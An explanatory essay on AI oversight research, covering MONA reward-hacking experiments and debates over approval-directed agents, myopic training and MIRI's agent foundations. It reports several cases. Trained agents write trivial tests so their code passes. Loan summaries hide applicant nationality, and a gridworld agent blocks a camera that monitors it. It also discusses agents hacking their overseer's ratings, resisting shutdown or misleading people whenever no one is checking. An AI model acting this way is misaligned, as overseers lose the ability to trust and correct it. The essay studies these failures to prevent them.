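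The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward but did better on tests it hadn't seen.

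The second environment was the loan task, where the model got a reward of 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one. Without using nationality, it could be right only 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this, while the ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in its summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed a penalty so that it rewarded open mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

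In the third environment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data that Farquhar's team released. The last row shows Heath's own best result with a learned overseer.

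| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a program that already knew the best acceptable policy. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The absence of hacking in his run isn't very reassuring, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few opportunities to hack. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might produce either competence or hacking.

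Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA reduces performance. An agent trained with it would be unlikely to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played that experts at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually detect and correct. MONA can be useful even if the overseer is imperfect. They proved that if approval reflects how well some expert would do from each point onward, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

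Their advice on step size reflects the same trade-off as the choice between rating actions and rating plans. Each step should be small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. The more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the further ahead the researchers could let it plan before it began to hack. But designers won't usually know how many steps a hack takes. Planning further ahead can also reduce the agent's total reward. In one small example, an agent gets a total of 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

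The overseer also has to decide whose future actions to imagine. In the most cautious version, Hugh asks whether a step would help if he finished the job himself. This avoids predicting Arthur, but it rules out any plan that Hugh couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that Hugh will often do better to assume that Arthur continues. Hugh could also consult a prediction market, but if the traders foresaw that a summary would earn a high reward and didn't mention that it contained the applicant's nationality, he would approve a hack that he didn't understand.

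### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

MONA removes a reason for training to produce long-term schemes, but the trained agent may still think far ahead. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2020 when arguing against myopic training in general. Suppose a far-sighted supervisor approves of each action that will help an agent collect berries. The agent may learn to do whatever leads to more berries, including gathering resources and influence, because those actions earn approval.

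Ngo also argued that approval puts a heavy burden on the supervisor, who has to work out consequences that the agent could have worked out for itself. A supervisor who could rate every action perfectly could provide perfect long-term rewards instead, for example by subtracting the rating of the best available action from the rating of the action taken. The reward is then 0 for the best action and negative for every other action, so even an agent that maximises its total reward takes the best action each time.

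This conversion is fragile if the agent makes mistakes. Say Arthur loses an average of 0.01 in approval per step through small errors, and could lose 0.2 once on a hack that makes Hugh rate every action equally from then on. After 20 steps, the avoided losses make up for the 0.2. An agent trained on one step at a time has no reason to accept the initial loss.

Defenders of myopic training replied similarly that a small error in a reward can give a planning agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, whereas a small error in approval probably won't make a catastrophic action look good. If Hugh saw the berry collector trying to take over the world, he would disapprove. He could also specify a reward that penalises the attempt, but they thought people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards. They largely agreed with Ngo that myopic training is unlikely to make a generally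 intelligent system think myopically.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defended a version that doesn't use ratings. The overseer writes his own answer and training rewards the model for matching it, so nobody judges the model's answer by its consequences. But if the overseer plans ahead to find his answers, the model may have to learn to plan ahead too. Another critic doubted that myopia could survive in powerful systems, and suspected that it occurs only with toy objectives.

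In 2021, Hubinger and Adam Shimi proposed building myopia into the agent's reasoning. Their decision theory, LCDT, is a form of CDT in which the agent assumes its action can't affect the decisions of any agent, including its later self. Such an agent should see no point in deceiving anyone, since deception works by changing what someone decides.

But the assumption is false, which can make ordinary work difficult. In the earlier repair, taking the pump apart is worth −3 and then fitting a new part is worth 10. Arthur's later self will fit the part only if the pump is in pieces, but if it uses LCDT, Arthur has to ignore that connection. Suppose it expects the part to be fitted with probability *x*, its present estimate of the chance that it will take the pump apart. Starting the repair is then worth 10*x* − 3, so Arthur starts only if it already thinks it is more than 30% likely to. It can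 therefore consistently predict either that it will repair the pump or that it won't.

LCDT is also hard to combine with approval, because Hugh's rating is a decision. If he rates only the action Arthur takes, Arthur believes its choice can't affect the rating, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If Hugh rates every action, Arthur can use forecasts of his ratings, but it may then hack him because it expects to hack him.

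The program also needs a way to recognise agents. If it counts Hugh as an agent but treats the computer that stores his ratings as ordinary machinery, it can still calculate a benefit from tampering with the computer.

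## How much harm would errors in these foundations do?

In his case for approval direction, Christiano allows that Arthur, the approval-directed agent, might run on a wrong decision theory or a bad prior, but argues that this would do little harm. Hugh, the overseer, would give the resulting bad actions low ratings, so Arthur wouldn't take them.

How far this answers MIRI depends on what people want a theory of rational agency for. They might need one:

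- to state what the agent should do
- to build an agent that does it well
- to have grounds for trusting that agent

Soares and Fallenstein want a theory for stating the problem and for trusting the solution. They think researchers can work on stating the problem now, but can't explain why a particular machine should solve it until there are practical designs. They don't claim that anyone needs the theory to build such a machine. Soares has said he would be less worried if nobody could build a highly capable system without it.

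In Christiano's design, V(a) defines what the agent, Arthur, should do. In Arbital's essay on abstract approval-direction, Christiano argues that a proof that Arthur picks the action with the highest V would justify about as much confidence as a proof that a goal-directed agent maximises a suitable utility function. Neither proof exists, so his argument about trust must rest on what happens when parts of the design are wrong.

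### Mistakes that the overseer can correct

Suppose an AI system starts with a prior that gives almost no probability to slow-acting poisons. A goal-directed system uses this prior to judge any proposed successor. One that took slow poisons seriously would seem to waste effort on an imaginary danger, so the system keeps its prior and passes it on. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, could make the same mistake in its early work, but it chooses the next system's prior based on what Hugh, its overseer, would approve of.

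Christiano has pointed out that many decision theories and priors are stable, because an agent that has one sees no reason to change it. He describes a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how an agent would eventually have the right ones. By his account, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that starts with them, or with some undiscovered way of handling its uncertainty about them, while Christiano imagines an agent that arrives at them by deferring to people and may use the wrong ones until then.

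Similarly, a goal-directed agent has a reason to resist an order to shut down if it thinks it could serve its users better by staying on. Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down higher than staying on, even if Arthur disagrees. Hugh might make an exception when Arthur has important information, but Hugh decides when that applies.

People wouldn't have to correct such systems forever. In Arbital's essay on act-based agents, Christiano says that relying on human involvement has to work, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is today. He sees little reason to plan further ahead.

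### Errors inside a single decision

Hugh's ratings guide Arthur's final action, but Arthur makes many smaller decisions while working out that action, such as which facts to look up and when to stop thinking. A bad decision theory might cause harm through these internal decisions. Christiano considers two standards for them.

Suppose Arthur is ordering Hugh's lunch and running out of memory. Its memory manager could delete a note about Hugh's nut allergy. One standard for judging this decision is the action Arthur ends up taking. Deleting the note is bad because it leads Arthur to order a dish Hugh would rate 0.1 instead of one he would rate 0.9. The other standard is a separate approval function, Vᵢ, for each kind of internal decision *i*. The memory manager then decides based on how good it would be to delete the note, given everything that would follow.

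Christiano prefers separate approval functions where designers can make them work, and he suggests that existing methods already approximate them. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, works out how each connection in the network affected the final score. In his terms, it uses simple rules of thumb about how each Vᵢ relates to V. If these rules are too crude, the system may in effect still be judging everything by the final action.

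Judging internal decisions by the final action makes Arthur goal-directed on the inside, with a high V(a) as the goal. Christiano doesn't think this brings back the need for a theory of goal-directed agents, because an internal decision affects the goal just by causing the final action, so the goal isn't especially subtle. He also argues that if a bad theory leads Arthur towards a bad action, that action gets a low rating. To show that the theory is dangerous, a critic would have to describe an error that causes irreversible trouble while Arthur is still computing a single action, which Christiano finds implausible in most cases.

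He allows one possible exception, which is extortion. Someone might threaten the memory manager into forgetting an important fact by running many copies of it in situations where forgetting brings a reward. Suppose there are 999 copies, each of which gets 1 for forgetting the allergy and 0 for keeping it. If the real memory manager can't tell whether it is one of them, it might give itself one chance in 1,000 of being real:

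- forgetting = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.9991
- keeping = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

Arthur therefore deletes the note. Hugh would object to the lunch that follows, but Arthur can no longer predict this because it has lost the fact it needed.

Christiano doesn't take extortion very seriously for Arthur as a whole, and takes the internal version even less seriously. He thinks it will deserve attention once researchers have dealt with more immediate problems. A powerful predictor might be vulnerable, but a memory manager that follows a fixed rule isn't, because it doesn't reason about whether it is a copy. In the same essay, Christiano lists the related worry that a system may be hard to train to predict what it will see in reality if most copies of it are in simulations. Many people would want to influence a powerful system's predictions if they could do so easily. For Arthur, the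 prediction at risk could be Hugh's rating.

Another possible objection is that existing theories of goal-directed behaviour are too incomplete to serve as a standard. Christiano is unpersuaded, because he doesn't see how further research would produce much clearer formal targets. He expects the main difficulty to be proving anything about the algorithms that work best. Some people hope that understanding rational agency will suggest algorithms that are effective and easy to analyse, but he calls this a "long shot".

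### When the predicted rating is wrong

Christiano's argument relies on Arthur predicting that Hugh would give a bad action a low rating. A simple calculation shows which errors this prediction can stop. Suppose Arthur always considers asking Hugh what to do, which Hugh would rate 0.5, and suppose none of Arthur's estimates is off by more than 0.05. Arthur then expects at least 0.45 for asking, so whatever it chooses must have an estimate of at least 0.45 and a true rating of at least 0.40. In general, if no estimate is off by more than *e*:

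V(chosen action) ≥ V(asking) − 2e

This holds however badly Arthur searches for actions. A faulty decision theory inside the search might make Arthur miss an action worth 0.9 and settle for one worth 0.6, but it can't make Arthur choose one worth 0.1. For errors of this kind, Christiano is right that a theory of rational agency would add little safety. But the limit depends on the largest rating error among all the actions Arthur considers, so one badly overrated action is enough to break it.

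Self-reference can produce errors that large. In the five-and-ten problem with earned ratings, Arthur can expect a rating of 0 for an action that would earn 1. This does little harm if Arthur only takes the smaller banknote. It is more serious if the underrated action is asking Hugh or reporting a fault, because Arthur then avoids the actions that would lead to a correction. If Arthur learned this belief from experience, Hugh could correct it by making Arthur report a fault once and rating the report highly. If the belief follows from a proof about Arthur's code, someone has to change the code. The spurious proof fails when ratings are hypothetical and V is a function, so this objection to Christiano's argument fails in that case.

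Forecast ratings cause the most trouble. In the example of NULL and HACK, Arthur hacks Hugh if it estimates its own chance of doing so at more than 1/6. If the correct figure is 10% but Arthur estimates 20%, NULL has a forecast rating of 0.48 and HACK has 0.52, so Arthur hacks. The unaltered Hugh would have rated this badly, but Arthur also takes the altered Hugh's rating into account. A small error in self-prediction has led to irreversible trouble in one action, which is what Christiano asked his critics to describe. The fault lies more in the definition of approval than in Arthur's decision theory, and using hypothetical ratings would largely remove it.

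Changing the definition doesn't help with logical uncertainty, because Arthur still has to guess the result of reflection that nobody has carried out. The harm depends on whether Hugh can correct a bad guess before it does serious damage. Suppose Arthur overrates a certain kind of repair and makes 100 such repairs a day, of which Hugh reviews one in a hundred. After a week Hugh has seen about seven and can correct the estimate, but Arthur has already made about 700 slightly bad repairs. If Arthur overrates the release of a new microbe, the first release may do the damage before anyone has reviewed it. Christiano's argument therefore holds for the repairs but not for the microbe, unless Arthur recognises that the case is unusual and asks first.

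Hugh can also be mistaken even when Arthur predicts him perfectly. Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI safety, gives an example from bargaining. Christiano had suggested that two AI systems with equal influence could jointly create a powerful agent to secure resources for them, and later flip a coin to decide which of them could use the resources. They could still agree on something better before the flip. Dai objected that this plan could be a terrible deal for one side.

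Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and without the deal each side would have 50. With the coin, the winner gets 99 and the loser 1. System A values resources in proportion to their amount, so the coin is worth 50 to it, the same as before. System B's utility is the logarithm of what it gets:

½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 2.30 ≈ ln 9.95

So B values the coin flip no more than a guaranteed 10 units. A can now demand almost 90 units, and B would still rather agree than flip the coin. If Hugh approved of the coin flip on B's behalf without noticing this, he might not be able to undo it.

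Christiano replied that B's position without the deal might not be secure, because A could keep making risky bets until it had lost everything or gained enough to win outright. He also thought people could treat bargaining and controlling AI as separate problems. Dai doubted that anyone could foresee all the urgent philosophical problems of this kind. A goal-directed agent whose designers had made the same mistake about bargaining would also do badly, so the problem limits how much Hugh's corrections can achieve but isn't specific to approval direction.

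### A predictor with the wrong theory of people

Yudkowsky objected that a system predicting Hugh might learn the mistaken theory that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility. In the worst case, it could kill its users because the theory implied that people would approve.

Christiano argued that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they don't approve of being killed. He compared the good-enough interpretations of human preferences to a huge crater around the right one. In his view, an agent that starts anywhere in the crater asks its users what to do and doesn't manipulate them, which over time leads it to the right interpretation.

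Christiano was "not impressed" by Yudkowsky's objection. The prediction that users would approve of their own deaths looks comically bad to a person. Christiano thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the flaw might look obvious to us partly because we are humans predicting other humans.

Arthur may avoid harm from a wrong theory of Hugh if it recognises that it is uncertain. Suppose Arthur has two theories that fit all of Hugh's past ratings equally well but differ about one drastic action. The utility-maximising theory predicts that Hugh would rate the action 1, and the correct theory predicts 0. Both predict that he would rate being asked about it 0.9. Arthur takes the action only if it gives the wrong theory a probability above 90%. Below that, it asks Hugh, and his answer shows which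 theory is right. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest if Arthur's prior makes it confident in one simple theory of human choice before Hugh has said anything about such cases.

Ryan Carey raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. The crater may be wide if Arthur picks from the sorts of things people do, because actions close to good ones are then usually good too. But an agent that searches for the highest rating may find a strange action that the model wrongly scores very highly. Carey mentioned quantilizing, which means picking at random from the best-scoring part of a known range of human actions. If one human action in a million is disastrous and Arthur picks at random from the top 1%, its chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, even if the model puts every disastrous action in that top 1%. However, Arthur then rarely finds the best action.

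### Predictions that people can check

Jessica Taylor gave another reason to prefer predicting what people will do to working out their values. A goal-directed agent might infer people's values from their behavior, but nobody can observe whether it got them right, so its designers would have to get its decision theory, priors and model of human error right the first time. Designers can test short-term predictions against what people then do, so a somewhat wrong prior probably does no great harm. Taylor accepted that the procedure for using the predictions could still have flaws, but thought it would be much easier to design than a complete theory of human values.

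One critic replied that the designers needn't finish working out human psychology themselves. The critic argued that humans could presumably work out the values of an intelligent alien species, given enough time and the aliens' cooperation, and that researchers could leave the similar work on humans to the AI if they could state exactly what would count as success. Christiano answered that it was far from clear how to state this, and that even simple models of people cast doubt on the idea that a person has one fixed set of preferences, since a person might be made up of several processes with different goals.

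Taylor's argument supports approval direction only if somebody can check the ratings. Elsewhere, she describes a learning problem as a task whose output people could score with less than about two weeks' work. Predicting V(a) is a learning problem if V(a) is what Hugh would say after a few hours, but not if it is what he would say after years of thought, in which case Arthur's prior matters again. Christiano and MIRI agree that an AI system should be able to learn simple rules of reasoning that carry over to questions nobody can check. Taylor thought this was one place where research into the foundations would help both sides.

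### Does trust require a theory?

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* links to two posts on this dispute. One explains why Christiano and MIRI's researchers were pursuing different research. In the other, Taylor explains the motivation for MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent designs", which includes decision theory and logical uncertainty. She distinguishes the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that training or search produces inside it. In AlphaGo, for example, the designers understood how the program searched through possible moves, but not how its neural network recognised good ones.

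As Taylor presents MIRI's concern, the first AI systems that can change the course of history will be good at long-term planning. Under ordinary development, this planning will happen in parts that nobody understands. Those parts will probably have goals that don't match what people want, and the result will be a catastrophe.

If this happened in the part of Arthur that predicts Hugh, low ratings wouldn't protect anyone, because the faulty part would be estimating those ratings. It could predict Hugh accurately whenever someone was checking, yet mislead Arthur about one important action. Christiano's argument about correction therefore works only if people already have reason to trust the predictor. But that doesn't mean decision theory would supply those reasons. Taylor herself notes that MIRI's focus on such topics rests mostly on intuitions that are hard to argue for explicitly.

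Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed MIRI's research in 2017. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that a misaligned advanced system could cause a catastrophe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people were likely to build. He estimated around a 20% chance that the research would help significantly, even if it matured and little other safety work was done. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other approaches to leave it little to add.

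Dewey preferred training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of reasoning steps that people endorsed. This resembles Christiano's separate approval functions for internal decisions and has the same weakness, because people can approve of every step without approving of the result. But Dewey thought such systems might need logical uncertainty or better priors to be reliable.

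Soares replied that some small early design choices are very hard to make up for later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. But he thought a badly flawed system was more likely to fail to work, or to be misaligned in a way its makers could easily see, than to cause a catastrophe.

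Soares also didn't claim that each unsolved problem leads to its own disaster. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes him as saying that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first very capable systems in a general way, and so deal with deception, unstable goals and other failures. Christiano asks critics for a particular error that causes irreversible harm within one action. Such an example would count against his design, but the lack of one wouldn't refute Soares, whose case doesn't depend on naming the error in advance.

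The kind of theory matters too. Rice and Manheim distinguish between a theory precise enough to build at least one agent that people understand and one that can roughly predict how any agent will behave. If Arthur is a trained neural network, knowing how to build some other agent from scratch gives people little reason to trust Arthur. They would need the second, more ambitious kind of theory, or at least a clearer idea of what to look for. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise enough to support several further layers of reasoning about real systems. Christiano likewise sees reasons to expect good reasoning to be "messy".

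Some critics doubt that questions about embedded agency have answers. They compare them with the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap, which may only show that "heap" is a vague word. The question "What would have happened if the agent had acted differently?" might be vague in the same way, with different answers useful for different purposes and no single correct one. If so, designers have no correct theory to wait for, and relying on Hugh's ordinary judgment looks more reasonable. But Arthur would still have to predict that judgment in unfamiliar cases, where the vagueness matters most.

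Research on these questions doesn't have to assume they have a single correct answer. Abram Demski, whom Rice and Manheim quote, doesn't believe there is "a true decision theory out there in the world". He works on the subject because he is still confused about it, and he thinks AI safety looks fairly hopeless while researchers are so confused about what they mean by intelligence and agency.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still messy and imprecise. Taylor suggested a way to make this disagreement more precise. She expected that an agent that followed people's short-term preferences should avoid the problems of decision theory, but she thought MIRI was wary because those problems might come back when someone tried to define such an agent exactly. She proposed building toy models of agents that have short-term preferences but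 no proper utility function, to see whether the problems returned. She warned that these models might be very hard to formalise.
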